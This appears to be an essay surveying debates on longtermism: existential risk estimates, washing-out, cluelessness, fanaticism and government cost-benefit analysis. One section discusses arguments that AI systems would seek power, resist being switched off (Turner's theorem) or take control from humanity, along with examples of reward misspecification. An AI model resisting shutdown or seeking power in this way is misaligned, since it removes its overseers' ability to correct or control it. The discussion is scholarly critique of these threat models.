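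The argument has difficulties. A system that can stop anyone from building a plague can probably also stop anyone from resisting whoever controls it. The world might then avoid extinction only by becoming a permanent dictatorship. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can't rely on it to make the future safe, but they also lose one of the main reasons to think the present risk is as high as 20%.

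A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by 1% is then worth about 0.21 centuries, 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high. Thorstad's objections may justify a low probability, but not zero. But almost all of the 0.21 comes from the scenario in which the risk falls, and she has had to guess how likely that is.

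### Mistakes in the mathematics

Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives also depends on later centuries being safe. Suppose the cut gives humanity an extra one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years. The risk in each of the next ten million centuries would then have to be below about two in a million. Thorstad says that overlooking this requirement confuses cumulative risk with the risk in a single period (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023, the working paper behind his 2024 article). A reduction that sounds tiny requires an enormous improvement in safety, most of which our descendants would have to bring about.

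Another mistake is to ignore background risk. People saved from a pandemic still face every other danger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose pandemic figures Greaves and MacAskill used, assumed that without a pandemic ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their methods of estimating the risk, spending $250 billion on prevention costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century and the spending lowers it only in the present century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000, still above his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health programmes.

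Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists confuse the number of people the world could support with the number who are likely to live. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and in many countries they have fewer than two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future people, the AI spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider would save 0.03 lives per $100, barely more than spending on bednets. Raising birth rates might then do more for total future wellbeing than preventing extinction.

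People may not keep having small families for thousands of years. Groups that have many children could eventually make up most of the population, or new technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that their children don't always share their parents' wish for large families, and that washing machines and fertility treatment haven't reversed the decline so far. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in 2200, but much weaker evidence about the year 10,000. Even a 1% chance that ten billion people live in every century for a million years adds 10¹² to the expected number of future people. At that level, $100 spent on AI saves one life, 40 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

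### What if the population doesn't recover?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use population models to examine how different extinction is from other disasters. They find that the usual argument for putting extinction first depends on the population partly recovering after a smaller catastrophe. They conclude that, in standard models, some other interventions do at least as much good for their cost as reducing the risk of extinction.

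The case for putting extinction first depends heavily on whether the population would recover from smaller catastrophes. Suppose a war kills 10% of the world's population at random, and the survivors have as many children each as they would have had anyway. Every later generation is then 10% smaller, so the war prevents a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. If such a war is more than ten times as likely as extinction, and the same spending would reduce either risk by the same proportion, preventing the war is the better investment.

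The same assumption would overturn Parfit's judgement about his two nuclear wars. If the population never recovered, the war that killed 99% of people would also remove about 99% of later generations, and killing the last 1% would add comparatively little. Europe's population did recover after the Black Death, but it had been limited by food, and the survivors had more land. When people have small families by choice, it is less clear that a disaster would make them want more children. A longtermist who isn't sure about recovery has good reason to try to prevent famines and wars as well as extinction.

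### Survival or a better future

All of these models treat a century's value as something we can't change. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future we get if we survive should be a priority for longtermists, comparable to survival itself. He distinguishes *surviving*, which means avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from *flourishing*, which is how good the future is if we survive. A takeover by AI systems with worthless goals counts as a failure to survive even if those systems last for billions of years.

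MacAskill thinks that our chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but that a future in which we survive will on average be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, where 1 is the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk at 20%, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Improving the future we get if we survive from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

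The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, which may seem low for a world of rich, free and healthy people. MacAskill is comparing that world with the best feasible future, and he thinks that a society like ours without its most glaring flaws could be closer in value to today's world than to that ideal. Someone who thinks such a society is 90% as good as the best gets the opposite result. With an 80% chance of survival, guaranteeing survival is then worth 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. Perfecting the future is worth more whenever our score for flourishing is lower than our chance of survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range of plausible inputs for which perfecting the future is worth between 1.9 and 9,801 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

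Forethought also argues that a world we save from catastrophe is likely to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is 19% as good as the best. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is only 1% as good as the best. The average risk is 20% and the average quality is 10%, as before. But if our efforts prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we have saved is then worth 1.9% of the best on average, so raising the chance of survival does only about a fifth as much good as the 10% average suggests.

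### How much can anyone do about it?

We can't tell from the size of a gap how much of it a grant would close. On MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on survival would do as much good as $1 billion spent on flourishing if it closed 36 times as large a share of its gap. A company can pay researchers to work on alignment without anyone else's agreement, but rules on settling space or on the rights of digital minds usually need governments, perhaps many of them. Work on such rules may also take too long to affect decisions about superintelligence. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two causes are "in the same ballpark", and he isn't confident that flourishing comes first.

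However, more people already want to prevent catastrophes. Americans don't need to care about future generations to pay for protection against a plague, but few people worry about whether our descendants will make good use of other star systems. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. But people may neglect a problem because they don't want it solved. For example, voters could oppose rights for AI systems if those rights came at their expense.

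*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse replies that they omitted such futures to keep the argument focused, and that these may well be worth attention. Including them would lower the value of survival and give longtermists another reason to work on the quality of the future, for example by preventing a regime that makes most of its subjects miserable.

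Ord's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, "Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory", gives a useful way to compare these projects. He pictures humanity's future as a curve whose height at each moment is the value of life at that time. The area under the curve is the total value. Reducing extinction risk makes it less likely that the curve stops early. Other actions might raise the whole curve, or shift it earlier so that progress comes sooner. Getting every future invention a year earlier would add at most about one year at the highest level we ever reach, which is tiny compared with raising the curve by 1% for a million years.

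Improving the whole future also compares well with reducing existential risk. If the risk this century is 20%, making everything that follows 1% better is worth four times as much as cutting the risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%. We have an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy the improvement, while the cut raises our chance of surviving by only 0.2 percentage points. This ratio is the same whether the risk later falls or stays high. But the improvement has to last as long as humanity does, and it is much easier to say what would count as preventing extinction than to name a reform that would last a million years.

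### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How far a longtermist can move beyond existential risk depends partly on which version of the view she accepts. On minimal longtermism, philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put much more effort into reducing existential risks from new technology. A minimal longtermist can still think that nothing else we do has a predictable effect on the far future, and that most decisions have nothing to do with it. She can also think that once the world spends, say, 2% of its income on those risks, further money would do more good if spent on the near future.

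Expansive longtermists disagree on all these points. They think there are many ways to improve the far future, that it matters in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true for decades even if society devoted more than half of its income to improving it. On this view, even what you should have for breakfast may depend mainly on the effects thousands of years from now, whereas the minimal view has no implications for such choices. Greaves and Tarsney think the arguments for the expansive view are much more speculative than those for the minimal view.

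Someone who accepts only the minimal view should put existential risk first among far-future projects. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that "longtermism" might then be a misleading name for her position, because it could encourage funders to overrate hopeless projects just because they concern the distant future. She could still support a wide range of work, such as better education, which might produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics, and better forecasting, which might reveal dangers earlier. MacAskill's essays defend one part of the expansive view, that there are ways to help the far future besides reducing existential risk. A reader can accept this without thinking that the far future should guide everyday choices or deserves half of the world's income.

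### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Many longtermists think that AI is the largest existential risk this century, so their priorities depend heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) challenges one of the two main arguments for expecting such a catastrophe. The argument begins with "instrumental convergence", the idea that the same means, such as power or money, serve a wide range of ends. It concludes that AI systems with many different goals will seek power, and that a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals could take control from humanity for good.

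Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents, but he denies that they will therefore pursue it by any means. He would find money useful, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who forecasts catastrophe has to show that a wide range of AI systems would care so little about human beings that they would permanently disempower us.

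Researchers have trained systems with faulty goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that language models have a much better understanding of what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It refused when he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

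Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who concluded from it that AI systems would generally stop us from switching them off if they could. Being switched off leaves an AI with only one outcome, while staying on leaves it with many. So if we list everything an AI could bring about and how much it values each outcome, then shuffle the values among the outcomes, most shuffles favour staying on. Thorstad objects that developers don't choose an AI's values by shuffling them. A decent person who meets an old lady could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, but he isn't likely to commit a crime just because three of his four options are crimes.

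If these criticisms succeed, Thorstad thinks, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more attention relative to AI. But he doesn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a weak argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, if $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets unless the risk is below 1 in 4 million. Doubts about two arguments are far from enough to justify confidence that the risk is that low. But if other dangers keep the total risk at 20% a century, spending on AI safety does more good only if the AI risk is above 0.05%. Thorstad's doubts about AI could then be enough to favour bednets.

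Another reply is that Thorstad sets too high a standard. If companies build many powerful AI systems, one that seeks power over humanity might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most don't. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could tell right from wrong in an imaginary case, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would act on that knowledge when it had a real opportunity to take power. Thorstad's argument also doesn't address the danger that a dictator uses an obedient AI to stay in power.

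Finally, a longtermist who came to agree with Thorstad and worry less about AI might move her money to pandemic prevention rather than to bednets. Suppose the total risk is 20% a century, half of it from AI, and we then learn that AI is harmless. Humanity can now expect nine more centuries instead of four, so preventing a pandemic saves about twice as many future lives as before.

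## Can present choices predictably improve the far future?

A funder choosing between pandemic prevention, AI safety and bednets needs to estimate how much difference her money will make to people in the far future. According to the washing-out hypothesis, this difference is too small to matter, because the expected effects of our choices shrink over time faster than the stakes grow.

Suppose an action does one unit of good this century, and its expected good halves each century after that. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 units, even if humanity lasts for a billion years. But if the population also doubles every century, our shrinking influence reaches twice as many people each time, so every century contributes a full unit and nearly all the good lies in the far future. A large future population therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, because the total also depends on how fast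 our influence fades.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), sets out what it takes to make a lasting difference by moving the world into a better state. The state must be much better than the alternative, and we must be able to make it more likely. Both the state and the alternative must also last. Suppose a country passes a law protecting the press. The benefit ends if a later government repeals the law. It also ends after thirty years if the country would have passed a similar law by then anyway.

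In *The Scope of Longtermism*, Thorstad argues that few decisions meet such conditions. The chance that an action has any large effect may fall quickly with time, and where large effects remain possible, the good and bad ones may roughly cancel out. He allows that asteroid detection may be an exception. But a transport minister can't spend her budget on asteroid detection, and perhaps none of the roads and railways she can fund will have a predictable effect on the year 5000. This is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's claim, which concerns people who can spend money on any cause.

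Tarsney thinks that if we can't improve the far future, it is because we lack knowledge, not power. We are able to write any book we like, and someone who knew the chances of every consequence could write a book of instructions for humanity, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade people to follow it.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research to reduce existential risk, for example from new pathogens. He counts the research's benefits only if they come after the year 3022.

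The research raises humanity's chance of surviving until then by an amount *p*. Tarsney deliberately uses a figure for *p* he considers much too low. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, the chance would rise by one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. $1 million buys 20,000 of those hours, and a proportional share of the one-point increase gives *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

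After 3022, other events can still end the benefit, and *r* is the expected number of these "exogenous nullifying events" per year. Some are disasters. If the research saves humanity but a war destroys it in the year 4000, the research makes no difference after 4000. Others are replacements. If another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth ten million years after humanity died out, our survival makes a difference only until then. The chance that nothing has ended the benefit after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate.

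In the steady-state version, people never leave the Solar System. Civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year until, at the earliest, the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in 500 million years. Unless *r* is extremely small, the expected benefit of the research is about

*p* × 6 × 10⁹ / *r* = 0.00012 / *r* years of healthy life.

This is more than 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, which is fewer than one event every 80 million years. Even if nothing could ever undo the benefit, the research would be only six times as good as the health programme.

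In the space-settlement version, people start spreading outwards in 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million people. The research then does more good than the health programme if *r* is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. This threshold is much easier to meet because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If *r* falls by a factor of ten, the benefit typically lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars, so it can be 10,000 times as large.

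| Nullifying events | Research relative to health programme, steady state | Research relative to health programme, space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in a billion years | 4.7 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |

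Thorstad used an extinction risk that stays at 20% per century to challenge longtermists. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.002. At that rate, the health programme is far better in both versions.

The results also depend on *p*, though in the space-settlement version *p* matters less than *r*, because a tenfold rise in *p* makes the benefit only ten times as large. But plausible estimates of *p* vary widely. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 100 million for each $1 million. If humanity otherwise gets through the next thousand years, that is 500,000 times Tarsney's *p*. Even if people stay on Earth, the research then does more good than the health programme as long as *r* is below 0.6% a year, a rate that gives the benefit a 45% chance of ending in each century after 3022. In the case of extinction, washing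 out is therefore a serious concern on Tarsney's figure but a minor one on Greaves and MacAskill's.

The value of *r* also differs between projects. Tarsney suggests that it is probably higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later people can reverse a reform, or might have introduced it anyway. This is a problem for longtermists who, like MacAskill, want to improve the future as well as prevent extinction. If a constitutional reform has a 1% chance each year of losing its effect, that effect lasts only about a century on average.

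### Averaging over what we don't know

Nobody knows the true value of *r*, so Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to rely on a single figure and proposes minimum probabilities instead. If humanity survives the next thousand years, he would give it at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling space. If it does settle space, he would give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million or lower. Together these make a one-in-a-million chance that the research is 47 million times as good as the health programme. That possibility alone makes the research 47 times as good in expectation.

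Tarsney also considers a future in which our descendants surround stars with computers that run at least 10²⁴ happy simulated minds per star. If we also give this at least a one-in-a-million chance, given that people settle space, the research becomes about 160 billion times as good. A referee for the paper thought the chance of such a scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney finds this estimate overconfident, since the technology seems feasible and people would have reasons to want it, but he admits that the choice of minimum probabilities is partly subjective.

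The expected value is therefore high, but it depends on very small probabilities. The research has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference to humanity's survival, and nearly all of its 47-fold advantage comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ that the money does the good that justifies spending it. Tarsney thinks the relevant probability could be one in 100 million or higher under more optimistic assumptions. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives his challenge if we are willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities, but may not otherwise.

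### The record of long-range forecasts

Better forecasts could narrow these ranges, but there is little evidence that anyone can make them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance for events about five years away, although Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

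Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviews past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Its author found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because the predictions were often too vague to score. We therefore have little evidence that long-range forecasting works, but these attempts aren't strong evidence that it fails.

Some quantities are easier to forecast. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests six statistical models on ten economic variables in many countries. Simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. But a model can be well calibrated and still give a very wide range. A longtermist also needs to know how a particular grant would change the outcome, which is harder to predict than the outcome's likely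 range.

In *Essays on Longtermism*, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt argue that incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics make it hard to predict events decades or centuries ahead, according to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a reader's entry in an essay competition about the volume. In a nonlinear system, a small error about the present can grow into a large error about the future. A few more decades of data would not remove this problem, because we can never measure the present perfectly.

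One reply is that longtermists don't need to forecast distant events. *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the world could soon enter a persistent state. If a nuclear war killed everyone in 2040, we could confidently predict that there would be no people in 2540, though we have no idea what people would otherwise be doing then. This is a good reply for extinction, because a forecaster needs to predict only the next few decades, including whether a grant would make the war less likely, and that the result would persist. The reply is weaker for political reforms, which may not persist.

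The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that even persistent states let us look very far ahead. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have good effects more than a billion years from now. He may be right, but longtermists don't need to look that far ahead. In Tarsney's space-settlement version, if nullifying events happen once every 100,000 years, 99% of the research's benefit comes within about a million years.

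### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about distant effects, the first of which is simple cluelessness. Suppose you are deciding whether to go shopping on Tuesday or Wednesday. Either trip might delay a stranger on her way home, so that she conceives a different child, and one of that child's descendants might become a tyrant. You have no reason to think this is more likely on one day than the other, so the possibilities cancel out and you can go when the shop is quieter.

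Bednets are an example of complex cluelessness. If more children survive, the population may grow, which could put pressure on land and water or provide more workers and inventors. But parents who expect their children to survive may decide to have fewer. We have real reasons to expect the long-run effect to be good and others to expect it to be bad, and we don't know how to weigh them. We can't assume that they cancel out the way we did with the shopping trip.

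Greaves and MacAskill reply that funding AI safety isn't like choosing a day to go shopping, because safety research aims at a particular result. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But someone who thinks AI safety is a case of complex cluelessness doesn't have to claim that the odds are equal. A method that makes AI easier to control might prevent a disaster, but it might also encourage companies to build more powerful systems sooner, and she can say that she doesn't know how the two effects compare.

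### Imprecise probabilities

Mogensen examines this kind of uncertainty in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He suggests that when the evidence is very weak, it may be wrong to pick one probability. Instead, we should consider every probability the evidence permits, and we may choose an option unless another is better under all of them.

Suppose the most optimistic view we can't rule out is that spending $100 on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, and the most pessimistic is that it raises the risk by one in ten trillion. With 10¹⁴ future people, the $100 saves 100 lives in expectation on the first view and loses 10 on the second. Spending it on bednets saves 0.025 lives, counting only near-term benefits, so neither option is better on both views. With 10²⁴ future people, the range runs from a trillion lives saved to 100 billion lost. A larger future population widens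 the gap between the two views, so it can't settle which option we should choose.

However, the distant effects of bednets are also hard to judge, so this doesn't show that we should choose them. Mogensen argues that if we take those effects seriously, we may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to a charity that grants sick children's wishes. A critic of longtermism who thinks bednets are clearly better must explain why we may ignore effects that we can't estimate.

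Greaves and MacAskill answer that views this pessimistic are unreasonable given the evidence. They don't think any reasonable probability makes AI safety worth as little as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of their conclusion when we must settle on a single probability. Their answer is a judgement about what is reasonable, and it is much more convincing for an asteroid survey than for AI. It is hard to see how a better catalogue of asteroids could cause extinction, whereas even people who work on AI safety disagree about which projects do harm.

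A related worry concerns ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. If one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. This preference might seem to favour bednets, since we know much more about what they achieve. Greaves and MacAskill agree with the many theorists who consider it irrational.

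They add that an altruist who is averse to ambiguity should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not uncertainty about her own contribution. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if the next ball drawn from the urn with the unknown mix of red and black balls is red. If someone offers you a second $100 bet, on black for the same draw, you should take it, because you will then win exactly one of the bets whatever happens. In the same way, we already face an unknown risk of extinction, and work on pandemics may reduce our exposure to it even if we can't say how much the work achieves.

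### Longtermists in the Middle Ages

Sometimes nobody has thought of the most important considerations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They probably would not have realized that science could transform human life, or that they could do enormous good by bringing the scientific revolution forward. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Our ideas about the far future may look just as misguided in 800 years.

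Greaves and MacAskill give three replies. First, thinking of more considerations would probably change our estimates, but so would any other new information, and we still have to act on what we know. Second, we can allow for surprises by including a possibility that stands for everything we haven't thought of. Third, the best project may be one that nobody has imagined, but their argument requires only one known project that does more good than bednets.

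These replies show that a medieval longtermist might have been acting rationally, given what he knew, but not that we should expect his plans to do good. Even if he had allowed for considerations he hadn't thought of, he would have had no reason to expect them to count against the conversions in particular, so he could have gone ahead. Greaves and MacAskill would say that the violence was wrong anyway, because they accept moral constraints on pursuing the long-term good. But even peaceful missionary work could have been a poor way to help people in 2026.

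The example is a stronger objection to some longtermist projects than to others. If a medieval ruler had stopped a plague from spreading, we would still think he had done some good, whereas the value of forced conversion depended on religious beliefs that many people now reject. Preventing extinction is more like stopping the plague, though the case for it still assumes that the future will be good. Trying to settle which values will govern the world for a million years is more like forced conversion. Alignment research has a clear aim, but whether it does good overall also depends on who will control the AI systems and how they will use them.

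### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

In *against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani objects that by "fiddling with the numbers" a longtermist can use expected value to defeat any charitable cause. If a project looks too unlikely to succeed, she can always imagine a larger future population to compensate. Even if she chooses her numbers honestly, very large values can make up for very small probabilities.

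Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10²⁴ lives. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is

10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁴ = 10,000,

so it is ten times as good by expected value. But if you choose it, you will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Someone who had taken this gamble once every second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1% chance of having won even once. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain, moderate good, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways in which their argument might fail.

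However, fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject consistently. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas start with a certain benefit and improve it step by step. Suppose each step makes success 1% less likely but multiplies the number of lives saved by a million. A 99% chance of saving a billion people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a quadrillion seems better still. After about 4,600 steps, the chance of success is down to 10⁻²⁰. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

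We could avoid this conclusion by saying that, past some point, no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for a 1% fall in the chance of saving them. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. We could also deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better, but then we might have no best option to choose.

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable a world can be, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches the limit. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson points out that our choices might then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, because the more happy lives there were in the past, the closer the world already is to its limit and the less the gamble can add. It seems absurd to consult an Egyptologist before deciding how to help people in the future. Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism because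 the alternatives are worse.

A simpler proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who do this can end up making sacrifices to regain something they could have kept. Suppose your threshold is one in a million, and you own a ticket that will save 10 billion lives if a coin lands heads and the ticket then wins a one-in-a-million draw. Before the coin toss, the chance of winning is only 1 in 2 million, so you treat it as zero and would give up the ticket to save one life. If the coin then lands heads, the chance rises to one in a million and you can no longer ignore it. The ticket is now worth 10,000 lives in expectation, and you would give up 5,000 to get it back. You could have predicted before the toss that you would do this if the coin landed heads.

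Kosonen also argues, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. Tarsney thinks whether we may ignore small probabilities depends on how uncertain we are about everything of value that our choice won't affect. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that we must put existential risk first whenever doing so has the higher expected value, but he calls cases like his $1 million grant borderline.

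These arguments show that every known way of avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, but not that we must take the gamble, since giving up 1,000 lives for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success is also hard to accept. The question remains open, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves reject the objection only tentatively.

### Is concern about AI fanatical?

By longtermists' estimates, the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. Greaves and MacAskill assume 0.1%, the median AI researcher in the survey they cite gave 5%, and some people at AI companies say more than 10%. Worrying about a 5% chance of catastrophe is no more fanatical than worrying about a 5% chance of dying in an operation.

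The chance that a particular sum of money prevents the catastrophe is much smaller. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it is 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion and 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 donation. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the same money reduces it by the same proportion, the chances rise to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million.

Greaves and MacAskill compare society's 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe with the risks behind everyday precautions. A person has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying when she cycles 35 miles or drives 500, and we don't think it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. This shows that it is reasonable to give some weight to a 1 in 100,000 chance. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas spending $1 billion on AI safety instead of bednets would mean forgoing the chance to save about 250,000 lives. Thornley gives the same choice,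 between a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and near-certain help for many people, as an example of what might seem fanatical. A government that chose AI safety would have a 99.999% chance of giving up those lives without preventing a catastrophe.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the probabilities may be problematically small for an individual donor. But the donor's chance is small because she pays for a small share of a large project. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000, they would raise $1 billion and together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would fund the project if she controlled the whole $1 billion, but would refuse to contribute $10,000. If all the donors reasoned like this, the project would get no money.

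Cooperation doesn't justify the 10⁻²⁰ gamble in the same way. If all 8 billion people alive took it independently, the chance that even one of them won would be about 1 in 12 billion. Tarsney's 2 × 10⁻²⁰ is the product of two factors. The first, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, is small because $1 million is a tiny part of what humanity could spend, and more money would raise it. The second, one in a million, is the chance that people settle space and live there in great safety, which doesn't rise when more donors join in.

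A donor who relies on the largest population estimates may therefore be making a fanatical gamble, even if she is right that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who uses the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ people on Earth doesn't have to assume space settlement or digital minds. Like a voter in most elections, she is taking part in a large project and will probably make no difference. Whether that is reasonable depends mainly on whether $1 billion would prevent close to 1% of AI catastrophes.

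## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on longtermism?

A donor who distrusts every estimate of the future population can leave future people out and count only the 8 billion now alive. Greaves and MacAskill don't do this calculation, but it needs only one of their assumptions, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone and the risk is 10%. The expected number of lives saved is then

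10% × 1% × 8 billion = 8 million,

or 0.8 for each $100. Bednets save 0.025 for the same money.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Lives per $100, people now alive | Relative to bednets | Lives per $100 with 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | a third as good | 100 |
| 0.31% | 0.025 | equal | 310 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3 times as good | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 32 times as good | 10,000 |

The case for funding AI safety over bednets depends on longtermism only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.1%, the case relies on counting future people. At 5%, the median answer in the survey they cite, it doesn't, because $100 given to AI safety would save the lives of 0.4 people alive today, 16 times as many as bednets would. Someone who accepts the 5% should therefore still give to AI safety, even if they reject longtermism completely.

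A child saved by a bednet has more life ahead of her than the average victim of a catastrophe. If the child gains 65 years and the average victim loses 40, the break-even risk rises from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The assumption about cost also matters more than it did when the calculation included 10¹⁴ future people. At a risk of 1%, spending $1 billion on AI safety does more good than spending it on bednets only if it prevents at least 1 in 320 catastrophes, and nobody has shown that it would.

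### A cost-benefit analysis for the United States

US agencies use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on reducing the risk of death, to check whether a rule or project is worth more than it costs. Governments don't usually compare their spending with malaria prevention abroad. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing all three, even if future generations don't matter at all.

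"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

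Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI is developed by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would leave most people alive, so counting the whole 10% as a risk of death probably overstates that risk. But Ord's 3% for pandemics leaves out any that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.

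Their proposed package includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, support for nuclear inspectors, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

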